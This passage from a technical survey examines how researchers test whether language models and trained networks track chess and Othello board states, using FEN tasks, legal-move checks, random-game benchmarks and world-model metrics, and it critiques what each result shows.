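| Apply `a7a6` | Rank 7 becomes `1ppp1ppp`, rank 6 `p1n5` | It cannot update the board, or cannot rewrite the changed ranks |
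| Apply `a7a6 b5a4 g8f6` | `r1bqkb1r/1ppp1ppp/p1n2n2/4p3/B3P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 2 5` | It loses track as moves accumulate |

Copying is a weak test, because a model can reproduce the token `PPP` even if it can't identify the three pawns in it. Counting a given character in a rank and writing a rank backwards, two exercises that Kim and colleagues wrote as training material, would be better tests. Both require the model to identify the characters in each token, but neither requires chess knowledge.

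The test should cover converting a FEN into a diagram and a diagram into a FEN. A model that can do only the first might follow a game perfectly and still score zero on FEN prediction.

*ChessArena* reports results for the third task. It gave models a FEN and a square, sometimes an empty one, and had them name the piece there. Qwen3-8B was right 36.0% of the time, Qwen3-235B-A22B 80.5% and GPT-4.1 98.0%, while DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking made no mistakes in 200 questions. Since Qwen3-8B misreads most squares even when there are no moves to follow, its wrong answers after a move are hardly evidence about tracking. The choice of squares matters because at least half the board is always empty, so a model that always answered "empty" would do well on randomly chosen squares.

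Researchers can also give the model the position, so that it doesn't have to work it out from the notation. Wen and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece, so they added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts. Overall performance improved significantly, which means that some of the errors on harder chess questions came from misreading the position.

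The fourth task is most useful when given in both notations. A model that applies `a7a6` correctly to the diagram but not to the FEN has trouble with the notation. A model that can copy, convert and name pieces but gets the move wrong in both notations probably has trouble updating the board.

With several moves, the formula $A(n) = c\,p^n$ from the previous section can separate notation errors, which lower $c$, from update errors, which lower $p$. This doesn't work if the model writes a new FEN after each move, because each FEN may add another notation error.

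A model may also pass the separate tasks but fail to combine them. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three skills: converting FEN to a diagram, applying a move to a diagram, and converting a diagram back to FEN. When it had to do all three in a row, 97.5% of its answers were in the right format but only 0.3% were correct. It got 64.4% of ranks right, fewer than copying the input would have. Training on the whole sequence had produced exact matches 91.2% of the time. A failure on the fourth task therefore does not prove that any one component is missing, and it is worth repeating the task with an explicit instruction to draw the board first.

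### Reading a visible board and remembering a removed one

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) never ask models to answer in FEN. They start from Lichess puzzle positions, usually play 14 random legal moves to reach unfamiliar ones, and ask questions whose answers a chess program can check. For some questions, the model sees a diagram and must say, for example, whether a capture is legal, whether a piece is hanging (attacked and undefended), or what would be true after one or two more moves. For others, it gets only a list of moves and must count the pieces captured so far or give a legal move in the final position.

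The table shows error rates for some of the models when the prompt contained no FEN. "Thinking" means the model could write extended reasoning before it answered, as o3 and o4-mini always do.

| Model | Board visible | Board visible, moves to imagine | No board, count captures | No board, give a legal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
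| o4-mini | 2.0% | 7.0% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 22.7% | 48.0% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, thinking | 7.3% | 13.0% | 75.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no thinking | 49.3% | 52.0% | 83.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 53.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini with thinking fits the pattern expected of a model that can read a board but loses track of it over a long game. GPT-4o's results look similar, but its 51.3% error rate on the visible-board questions is no evidence that it could read the board, because those questions have yes-or-no answers and guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. Guessing a number of captures or a legal move succeeds far less often, so GPT-4o's higher error rates in the last two columns do not by themselves show that remembering the board was harder for it than reading it.

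The capture count is also a doubtful test of memory for the board. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, each move appears in SAN as well as UCI, so a capture is marked with an `x`. A model can count the black pieces taken by counting the `x` signs in White's moves, without knowing where any piece stands. Giving a legal move after more than forty moves is much closer to a test of tracking. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error rate of only 6.0% on that task, compared with 22.7% on the visible board, so an inability to follow a game does not explain why it misjudged attacks and defences.

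Thinking models had up to 16,000 tokens for reasoning. The others had 256 tokens for the whole answer, which is enough for a diagram or two but not for a board after every move. The difference between the two GPT-5.4-mini rows therefore includes the effect of having room to write out the board during the game.

In a second condition, Liu and colleagues added a FEN with two pieces swapped. The error rate of GPT-5.5 with thinking rose from 0.3% to 4.0% overall, and from 1.0% to 9.0% on the questions about imagined moves. For o3 the overall rate rose from 2.0% to 6.0%. Even these models sometimes relied on the FEN when they also had a correct diagram. These figures may understate the effect, since swapping two pieces leaves many answers unchanged.

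Some weaker models improved with the wrong FEN. On the legal-move question, where they had no diagram, GPT-4o's error rate fell from 90.0% to 46.0% and GLM-5's from 94.0% to 38.0%. This is probably because a FEN with two misplaced pieces was still far more accurate than the position they could reconstruct from the moves. If so, these models could read FEN well enough to use it, and they failed without it because they lost track of the board. A condition with a correct FEN would have settled this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

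### Whether a board written in the reasoning counts

Some models succeed only after drawing the board in their reasoning, as Qwen3-8B often does when given a FEN. People disagree about whether such a model holds a state.

One argument for counting written diagrams as tracking is that the model uses no outside program. It draws the first diagram, works out each change and reads the result back before it continues. The position is stored in the text instead of the activations, but the model still updates it. Given the theoretical limit described in the first section, requiring the model to track the board without written steps may also mean asking for something its design rules out for long games.

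The argument against having the model write out the board is that it changes the task. If the model draws a new diagram after each move, it only has to make one small edit to a board it can see, rather than follow the whole game. The written board may also have little influence on the answer. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that a model trained first to give the best move immediately, and then with reinforcement learning, produced reasoning that was inconsistent with the move it chose. A correct diagram in such reasoning would be poor evidence that the model used the board to choose its move.

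Tracking the board in writing can also fail. When *ChessArena* gave DeepSeek-R1 the moves as a long conversation instead of a FEN, the model tried to rebuild the board in its reasoning, and its share of legal moves fell from 82.5% to 44.6%. The 16,384-token limit may have cut off some of these attempts.

The answer should depend first on what the model was given. Redrawing a FEN from the prompt is translation, and it shows only that the model can read the notation. Building a diagram from a list of moves is state tracking, and it should count as tracking in writing if the model then uses the diagram. To test this, an experimenter can stop the model once it has drawn the Ruy Lopez position, delete the bishop from b5 in the diagram, and let the model continue. If the model then treats b5 as empty, it is working from the written board. If it retreats the bishop to a4, it is getting the position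 from somewhere else, either from its activations or by rereading the move list in the prompt.

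## Using legal moves as evidence of the board

An experimenter can avoid the trouble with FEN by asking the model to continue a game instead of asking it for a position. A chess library can then check whether the model's move is legal, and an illegal move may show which part of the board the model has wrong. The same check works in full games, which can also be used to rate the model. How strongly a legal move suggests that the model is tracking the board depends on what the prompt contained.

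### Asking where a piece can go

Toshniwal and colleagues gave their model a game in UCI followed by the start square of the next move, and checked whether its most probable next token was a square that the piece could legally reach. In the example from the first section, the moves are `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6` and the start square is f1, where White has a bishop. Wrong answers fall into four kinds:

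| Answer | Kind of error | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| f1 to a5 | Unreachable square | No piece moves this way, so the model has not learned the basic geometry |
| f1 to g1 | Wrong piece | A rook or king could make this move, so the model may have the wrong piece on f1 |
| f1 to h3 | Blocked path | A bishop moves this way, but White's pawn on g2 is in the way |
| c1 to g5, if Black's last move was `f8b4` | King left in check | The bishop on b4 gives check, and the c1 bishop can only block it on d2 |

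The test used 1,000 positions reached after 51 to 100 ply and left out pawn moves. For each position, Toshniwal and colleagues asked about the piece that moved next in the real game and about another piece that could legally move. The last three columns count errors for the piece that moved in the game.

| Training games | Legal, piece moved in the game | Legal, another piece | Wrong piece | Blocked path | King left in check |
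|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With more training games, the model almost stopped confusing one piece with another. It improved more slowly on blocked paths and checks, probably because they depend on several pieces at once. The best-trained model still gave an illegal answer in 7 of the 26 positions where the king was in check and a different piece had to deal with it. Such positions are too rare to affect the 97.7% average much.

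A second measure covers more than the model's first choice. The bishop on f1 has five legal squares, so Toshniwal and colleagues counted how many of the model's five most probable answers were legal. The best model scored 85.6% on this measure. The lower score is weak evidence that the model tracks the board poorly, because it learned from moves that people actually played, and that training did little to make it rank pointless legal moves highly.

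A more direct test of where the pieces stand used other models, trained on games in which a letter for the piece type sometimes appeared before a move. The prompt could end in `N`, and the right answer was the square of a knight that could move. With 200,000 training games, the model was right 100.0% of the time when the letter named the type of piece that moved next in the game, and 99.6% of the time when it named another type. This test is better evidence about piece locations than the end-square test, because the model hardly needs to know how the pieces move.

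Toshniwal and colleagues also limited the model's attention to the 50 most recent tokens, or 25 ply. Its share of legal answers fell from 74.0% to 69.5% with 15,000 training games and from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000. With 200,000 games, the published drop is smaller, from 97.7% to 95.8%, but the 95.8% may be a copying error. All five scores in its row are identical to those of the Performer, a different architecture, and the separate error counts confirm the Performer's scores. A limited window also may not hide the early moves completely, because each layer can pass on what the layer below gathered from older tokens. The results show that access to the full game helps, but not how much of the board a model could work out from 25 ply alone.

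### Comparing positions by the moves they allow

Harang and colleagues do ask for a FEN, but they score it by the moves it allows. Let $S$ be the true position and $\tilde S$ the one the model wrote. To measure precision, start from $\tilde S$, play $m$ random legal moves, and check whether the same sequence is legal from $S$. Recall works the other way round:

$$p_m = \Pr(\text{sequence is legal from } S \mid \text{drawn from } \tilde S)$$

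$$r_m = \Pr(\text{sequence is legal from } \tilde S \mid \text{drawn from } S)$$

Precision falls when the predicted position allows moves that are illegal in the real one, and recall falls when it rules out moves that are legal. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6, for example, White has 32 legal moves, including castling. Here is how two wrong predictions score with $m = 1$:

| Error in the predicted position | Characters to correct in the FEN | Moves it allows | Moves shared with the true position | $p_1$ | $r_1$ |
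|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White has lost the right to castle kingside | 1 | 31 | 31 | 100% | 96.9% |
| White's queen is on e2 instead of d1 | 2 | 34 | 28 | 82.4% | 87.5% |

The castling error removes one legal move and adds none. The misplaced queen adds five queen moves from e2 and a king move to d1, which the error leaves empty. It also removes the queen's real move to e2, a king move to e2, and two bishop retreats. The queen error therefore removes four times as many legal moves as the castling error and adds six false ones, although it has only twice as many wrong characters.

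The score for the same error depends on the position and on $m$. White can't castle before the fourth move, which is the seventh ply, so a wrong castling right in the starting position has no effect on a test with $m = 4$, and a model could get a perfect score with a wrong FEN. Edit distance, which counts the characters that need changing, can be small even for a serious error. Harang and colleagues point out that deleting a king may change only one character and leave more than 98% of squares correct, although the resulting position makes no sense.

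Longer sequences reveal more errors but are harder to sample, since most become illegal after a few moves when the prediction is poor. Harang and colleagues therefore take the sequences that are still legal at each step and estimate what share of their next moves is legal. Multiplying these shares gives $p_m$. If the share stays constant, the number of samples needed grows with the square of $m$ instead of exponentially.

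GPT-4o was given the opening parts of 10,000 Lichess games, cut at lengths from 5 to 50 moves, and asked for the FEN. With $m = 4$, average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If the share of legal moves had been the same at every step, it would have been about 88% for the shortest games and 35% for the longest. Random boards scored around 0.0008 in a comparison after five moves, so GPT-4o's early positions were much better than random guesses.

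Harang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's probability of producing a legal next move stayed close to one. If so, its moves were much better than the boards it wrote. But when Liu and colleagues gave it unfamiliar games without a board (see the previous section), it failed to give a legal move 90.0% of the time. This difference suggests that its legal moves in ordinary games depended a good deal on familiar patterns.

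### What an illegal move proves

After 1. d4 Nf6 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 Bb4, Black's bishop pins the knight on c3 to White's king, so the knight cannot move. A model that plays `c3b5` might have lost track of the bishop, or it might have tracked every piece correctly but missed the pin. An experimenter can tell these apart by asking the model which pieces are on b4, c3 and e1. If it names all three correctly, it more likely failed to apply the rule against exposing its own king to check.

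What a legal move shows also depends on the prompt. If the prompt gives the current position, the model doesn't need to track the game, so an illegal move suggests that it misread the position, misapplied the rules or answered in the wrong format. If the prompt also lists the legal moves, the model can choose one without looking at the board. Only a prompt that gives just the earlier moves tests state tracking, and even then the model can produce a legal move from familiar patterns. A later section covers how an opponent can exploit this by steering the game into positions where common replies are illegal.

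*ChessArena* tested models on the same 1,000 positions under all of these conditions. The table shows the share of moves that were legal. In the last column, the model received the game as a conversation averaging 47 turns and had to work out the position itself.

| Model | FEN and list of legal moves | FEN only | Earlier moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking | 99.8% | 90.7% | 43.6% |
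| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 89.8% | 64.2% | 75.3% |

The top three are thinking models, and all of them did worse when they had to reconstruct the board. The other three did slightly or clearly better without the FEN, which would be strange if their legal moves came from an accurate board. *ChessArena* offers an explanation for two of them, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which mostly reacted to the opponent's last move and seemed to be guessing. A guess that fits the last move is often legal, so GPT-4.1's 72.7% rate of legal moves is poor evidence that it was tracking the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did appear to reconstruct the board.

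A model given the list of legal moves can answer with a legal move even if it tracks almost none of the position. Qwen3-8B misreads most squares, as the previous section described, but it gave a legal move 96.2% of the time with the list, compared with 9.8% with the FEN alone. Qwen3-235B-A22B failed to give a legal move in about one position in ten even with the list. These failures are little evidence of how well it tracks the board, since it could have copied any move from the list.

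Models can also work out which moves are legal when asked and still play illegal ones. When *ChessArena* gave DeepSeek-R1 a FEN and asked for all the legal moves of one piece, 99.2% of the moves it listed were legal, and it found 98.4% of that piece's legal moves. When it had to choose a move to play from a FEN, only 82.5% of its choices were legal. An illegal move is therefore weak evidence that a model could not work out which moves were legal.

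### Illegal moves and ratings in full games

Full games add another complication, because benchmarks let models try again after an illegal move. The main ones also differ in what they supply:

| Benchmark | Current position | Earlier moves | Legal moves | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM CHESS* | Board diagram, on request | None | On request | 3 |
| *ChessArena*, most modes | FEN | Last 10 | Given to most models | 6 |
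| *ChessArena*, Blindfold mode | None | All, as a conversation | Given to some models | 6 |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | FEN and a diagram | All | Not given | 2 |

Suppose each of a model's attempts at a move has a 90% chance of being legal, independent of the others. Over 40 moves, the model would forfeit about 33% of games with two attempts per move, 4% with three and almost none with six. Real models may repeat the same mistake, so the differences are probably smaller, but readers still need to know how many attempts were allowed to interpret a forfeit rate.

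In *LLM CHESS*, models play Black against an opponent that moves at random. Models without special reasoning training lost 71.9% of their games by failing to produce a valid action or move, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. The models could request both the board and the legal moves, so most of these losses probably came more from failing to follow the procedure than from not knowing where the pieces were. Giving o4-mini the same information in the prompt, so that it didn't have to request it, raised its score from 73.3% to 96.7%, counting a draw as half a win.

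Withholding the list of legal moves tests whether a model can work them out. For this comparison, *LLM CHESS* supplied the position in FEN because the usual diagram doesn't show castling rights. Without the list, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's fell only from 95.0% to 86.7%. Each score comes from 30 games, so the smaller drop could be chance. The error message after an illegal move also contained the current FEN, so neither model ever had to work out the position from earlier moves.

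Against a chess engine, o3 on its low reasoning setting reached an Elo of 758, somewhat above the chess.com average of 611. In September 2025, Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that newer models such as GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. The LLM Chess leaderboard, which continues the benchmark, describes the reasoning models of 2025 as having mastered both the instructions and the game. It reports how much of the maximum game length a model completes before an invalid action ends the game. This measures reliability over many moves but doesn't distinguish an illegal move from a badly formatted request.

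In *ChessArena*'s own ratings, o3 scored 1948 without a list of legal moves, while Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players, scored 2220. The random player scored 1524, so these numbers are not comparable with ordinary chess ratings. The list raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating by about 200 points, from 1616 to 1819, but raised GPT-4.1's by only about 60. A later section covers whether such lists help in reward training.

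Some readers have drawn a much stronger conclusion from illegal moves. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, the blogger jonathan (2026) published Claude's analysis of results from ChessBench, a benchmark by the engineer Benjamin Brumfield. The accompanying document, *ChessBench* (2026), argues that the leading models play weakly because they lack an adequate internal board. Its main evidence is a coherence score, the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915.

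That number supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. Neither factor can exceed 1, so GPT-5.4 must have played at least 91.5% of its games without an illegal move. Coherence also didn't determine playing strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest Elo, 1149, despite a coherence of only 0.810, while GPT-5.4 had an Elo of 1029.

The other main argument in *ChessBench* is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. With the list, the model needs neither to know the position nor to apply the rules, so the improvement can't show which of the two it had failed to do, as *ChessBench* acknowledges. Even with the list, 27% of Claude Opus's moves were illegal, which suggests a problem with following the instructions. *ChessBench* doesn't specify whether the prompts included the current position. If they did, the illegal moves were not failures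 of state tracking.

Newer models rarely play illegal moves when they are given the board. These figures come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a separate leaderboard, as it stood in mid-November 2026. The words in brackets are reasoning settings, and the last column counts first attempts only.

| Player | Rating | Games | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
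| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | 2037 | 60 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Random player | 400 | 2,003 | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | −53 | 211 | 83.5% |

Several of these ratings are still imprecise. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has played 11 games, and the 95% confidence interval for its rating runs from 1637 to 2098. Ratings from different benchmarks are also not comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2037 here and 1149 on ChessBench, and o3 is rated 1334 here, 758 in *LLM CHESS* and 1948 in *ChessArena*.

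The share of legal moves no longer distinguishes the best models. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023, plays legal moves as often as GPT-6 Astra but is rated about 350 points lower. The random player never breaks a rule because it picks from the legal moves. GPT-4o, which chooses its own moves, is rated below the random player, partly because two illegal attempts in a row lose the game. Every model on this leaderboard also sees the current position before each move, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.5% legal moves show that it can read a board and apply the rules, but not that it could keep track of the game without seeing the board.

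## Testing on games unlike those in training

Human chess games are so similar that a network can track the board in most of them using shortcuts instead of the rules. For example, the UCI move `e1g1` in a human game usually means that White castles, so a network that always put a king on g1 and a rook on f1 would rarely be wrong. But a rook on e1 can also move to g1, and then the network would get both squares wrong. Testing on more human games would measure the network's accuracy more precisely but do little to expose this mistake, because the case would still be rare.

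Random legal play produces many more unusual cases. A program lists the legal moves, picks one uniformly at random, and repeats until the game ends. Kings move into the open and rooks leave their corners early, but every move is legal. A network should follow these games about as well as human ones if it has learned the rules, and less well if it relies on habits of human play.

### Following ten million games ply by ply

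The ten million games in the benchmark by Walker and Lyons come from Lichess, and the state after each ply consists of 75 labels:

| Part of the state | Labels | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 64 | Empty or one of twelve pieces |
| Side to move | 1 | White or Black |
| Castling rights | 4 | Yes or no for each right |
| En passant square | 2 | File and rank, or none |
| Halfmove clock and fullmove number | 4 | Two bytes for each counter |

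The main score is exact match on all 75 labels. These networks train directly on board states, not on predicting moves.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A transformer can look back at every earlier move each time it produces a state, while a recurrent network keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it after each move. Each architecture came in four sizes, from about 3 million to 43 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). There were three test sets of 10,000 games each:

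- Human games from the month after the training games, with an average length of 69 ply.
- Random games that ran until they ended, with an average length of 328 ply.
- Length-matched random games, which are the same random games cut to the lengths of the human ones.

The table gives results for the largest networks. The last three columns show the share of games in which the network got every state right.

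| Architecture | States, human | States, length-matched random | States, longer random | Games, human | Games, length-matched random | Games, longer random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 99.61% | 76.62% | 4.87% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 98.97% | 73.59% | 4.36% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 99.76% | 89.38% | 10.83% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 99.60% | 82.07% | 5.71% |

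On human games, the four networks were almost equally accurate, with at most five wrong states in 10,000. On random games of the same length, they made roughly 30 to 100 times as many errors. Still, a network that had learned only habits could hardly get 97% of these states completely right. The largest networks had evidently learned something close to the rules, but still made errors in positions that seldom occur in human games.

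Accuracy fell much further in smaller networks. With about 8 million parameters, the transformer got 74.4% of states right in human games and 39.1% in length-matched random ones. Recurrent networks of that size scored 96.6–99.1% on human games and 74.7–88.4% on the random ones. By about 18 million parameters, all four architectures exceeded 99.8% on human games, but their scores on length-matched random games still ranged from 92.5% to 98.1%. Tests on human games alone would have missed those differences.

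Neither unfamiliar moves nor memorized games explain the drop. All 1,968 distinct UCI moves in the random games also occur in the training games. About 17% of the move sequences leading to a test position also occur in training, but without them the largest networks still scored 99.93–99.98% on human games, so the habits that matter must be subtler than repeating a known opening.

Walker and Lyons calculated their margins of error by resampling the test games, not by training each network several times. The margins therefore don't measure how much a score would change if the same network were trained again, so small gaps, such as the one between Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet on length-matched games, may not be reliable.

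Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to choose chess moves and found that it consistently chose valid ones in situations very different from its training data. It did less well in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, where it played worse than programs that search ahead. The valid moves are good evidence that it had learned how pieces move, but choosing a valid move requires much less than tracking the whole board correctly.

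### Why the longer random games are harder

Accuracy on the longer random games depends heavily on how far the game has gone. The table shows the share of fully correct states for the largest networks at selected points.

| Ply | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 89.75% | 86.50% | 96.01% | 95.07% |
| 160–180 | 79.95% | 80.17% | 88.99% | 86.80% |
| 240–260 | 72.82% | 82.01% | 88.26% | 13.23% |
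| 320–340 | 37.61% | 34.53% | 46.44% | 1.25% |
| 400–420 | 0.04% | 14.34% | 20.74% | 0.00% |
| 500–520 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Gated DeltaNet had the lowest overall score, 61.19%, mainly because it miscounted moves. It got both move counters right in only 65.92% of states. Without the counters, the score covers the board state as defined in the first section, and Gated DeltaNet's accuracy rises to 87.43%. This is lower than Mamba-3's (92.01%) but higher than SLiCE's (84.64%) and the transformer's (81.10%).

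Much of the trouble with counters probably comes from the training data. An average human game ends around move 35, so the networks had few examples of a fullmove number above 120, which a game reaches by ply 240. At ply 500 the correct number is 251, which a network is unlikely to output if it has hardly ever had to before. Even at ply 500–520, where no network got any state fully right, 93–97% of the individual labels were correct. Experimenters who use long random games should therefore report accuracy without the counters and break it down by ply.

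### Comparing two histories

Another test for rules, from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compares pairs of games using only the probabilities that a model gives to possible next moves. If two move histories lead to the same state, the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them.

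The test of equal states is called compression. In chess, `g1f3 g8f6 b1c3` and `b1c3 g8f6 g1f3` reach the same position, so a model that tracks the board should allow the same moves after either. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its moves a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. They sample 30 continuations from the model after one history and check whether it accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them.

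The test of different states is called distinction. The same 20 moves are legal at the start of a game and in the position from the first section, where both players have moved their king's rooks and returned every piece to its starting square. The difference appears only when White tries to castle, as in `g1f3 b8c6 g2g3 a7a6 f1g2 b7b6 e1g1`. The last move is legal from the start of a game but not after the rook has moved, so an experimenter has to look seven ply ahead to tell the two states apart.

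Let $D$ be the set of continuations that are legal after one history but not after the other, and let $B$ contain those in $D$ whose final move is the first to reveal the difference. Let $\hat D$ and $\hat B$ be the same sets according to the model. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat D|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap D|}{|\hat B|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model recognises, and precision is the share of its supposed differences that are real.

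Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 to show why checking one move at a time is not enough. Players drop discs into seven columns, and any column with room is a legal choice. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it has no information about the board and its distinction recall is zero.

The experimenters then tested two existing transformers trained on Othello, a game in which each move places a disc and flips the opposing discs it traps. One was trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games made of random legal moves. In a further test, each model played whole games while the experimenters replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. The last three columns show how many games stayed legal throughout.

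| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No moves replaced | 1% replaced | 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The championship model's compression score of zero is weaker evidence against board tracking than it appears. Two move histories that lead to the same board can still give different evidence about how the players play, and a good predictor of human moves should use that evidence. The model might then give a legal but poor move a probability of 2% after one history and 0.5% after the other. The test counts this as a failure even if the model represents the board correctly both times. Compression is a fairer test of the synthetic model because random players have no style to infer.

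The games with replaced moves are much stronger evidence against the championship model, because it failed only if it made an illegal move. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so replacing 1% of moves changes at least one move in about 45% of games. Since 34% of games became illegal, the model must have made an illegal move in roughly three-quarters of the games with a replaced move. A later section covers Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments with random opening sequences.

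Random training data may help because it makes a model handle unusual states, but the amount of data could matter too. Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on Manhattan taxi directions, using 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes with simulated traffic, or 91 million random walks. The random-walk model scored 0.99 and 1.00 on distinction precision and recall, while neither of the others exceeded 0.37 on either measure. The traffic model had over ten times as much data as the shortest-route model and many more parameters but did hardly any better, so more data and parameters alone probably don't explain the random-walk model's advantage.

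Even the random-walk model scored only 0.50 on compression. When the test looked just one turn ahead, its score was a perfect 1.00.

### What a model learns from a few labelled boards

A model may also track only as much of the board as it needs to predict legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this with an inductive-bias test, which examines how a model generalises from a small number of examples. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled move sequences. They then checked which labels it gave to other sequences, and repeated this with 100 different sets of random labels.

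A model that generalises by board should give the same label to any two sequences that reach the same board and, across the repetitions, often give different labels to sequences that reach different boards. All the sequences came from reorderings of the same ten opening moves, so the model could not identify a board just by checking which moves had occurred. A score of 0 means the model does no better than an uninformative one, and a score of 1 is perfect.

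| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello games | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Not trained on Othello games | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Training to predict moves from 20 million games did not help the transformer at this task. After such training, four recurrent architectures all became better at treating equal boards alike but worse at telling different boards apart.

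The models were more likely to mistakenly give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write out the board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. They wrote that the model recovered "enough of" the board to work out the legal next moves.

The random labels make this a strict test, because similar boards are no more likely to share a label than dissimilar ones. A model that tracks every disc correctly might reasonably give the same label to two boards that differ by one disc, and lose points for it. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that the model has the board wrong than an illegal move would be. The scores still have some practical meaning, since models that did better on the test were also better at learning real properties of the board, such as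 which player had more discs.

### The limits of a fixed number of layers

Transformers face a theoretical limit, mentioned in the first section, on tracking games of unlimited length without writing anything down. They can combine information from different moves only once per layer, and a longer game doesn't add layers.

How much this matters depends on the kind of update. You can tell whether a light is on by counting how often someone flipped the switch and checking whether the number is odd. The order of the flips makes no difference, so a few rounds are enough for any number of them. Order does matter for swaps, since exchanging balls 1 and 3 and then balls 3 and 5 gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in reverse order. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) classifies state-tracking problems by how their updates combine,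 to work out which architectures can solve them.

In the chess proof mentioned in the first section, Merrill and colleagues swap the positions of a rook and four queens. In one example, a black rook stands on a8 and a black queen on c8. Black exchanges the two pieces in six moves through the sixth and seventh ranks, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1.

Their experiments agreed with the theory. Transformers needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy on longer sequences of rearrangements, while a simple recurrent network needed only one. Transformers also needed more layers on an easier problem in which order matters, although the theory doesn't rule out a fixed-depth solution for it. Training may therefore fail to find such a solution even where one could exist.

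Recurrence alone does not remove the limit. Merrill and colleagues proved that the limit also applies to the original Mamba, which updates each number in its summary separately and so cannot directly swap the contents of two places. Walker and Lyons tested the same idea in chess by comparing SLiCE, which mixes numbers in groups of eight, with a version that updates each number separately. Mixing raised accuracy on length-matched random games by 5 to 22 percentage points, depending on network size. A mixing network with 18.6 million parameters scored 94.4%, higher than the 91.3% of a non-mixing network with 27.2 million.

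The limit does not rule out tracking games of ordinary length. A network can combine neighbouring moves before it has computed the position, instead of applying them one at a time. For example, `e2e4` followed by `e4d5` moves whatever stood on e2 to d5. Combining moves in pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ ply, which is 7 rounds for an 80-ply game and 9 for a random game of 328 ply. A real network may need more layers than rounds, because castling, en passant and promotion need extra work and one round may take more than one layer.

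### How trained transformers follow swaps

Transformers do learn to combine steps in this way. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict the order of three or five objects after each step in sequences of 100 rearrangements. They then probed the models' activations and replaced some of them to find out how the models tracked the order.

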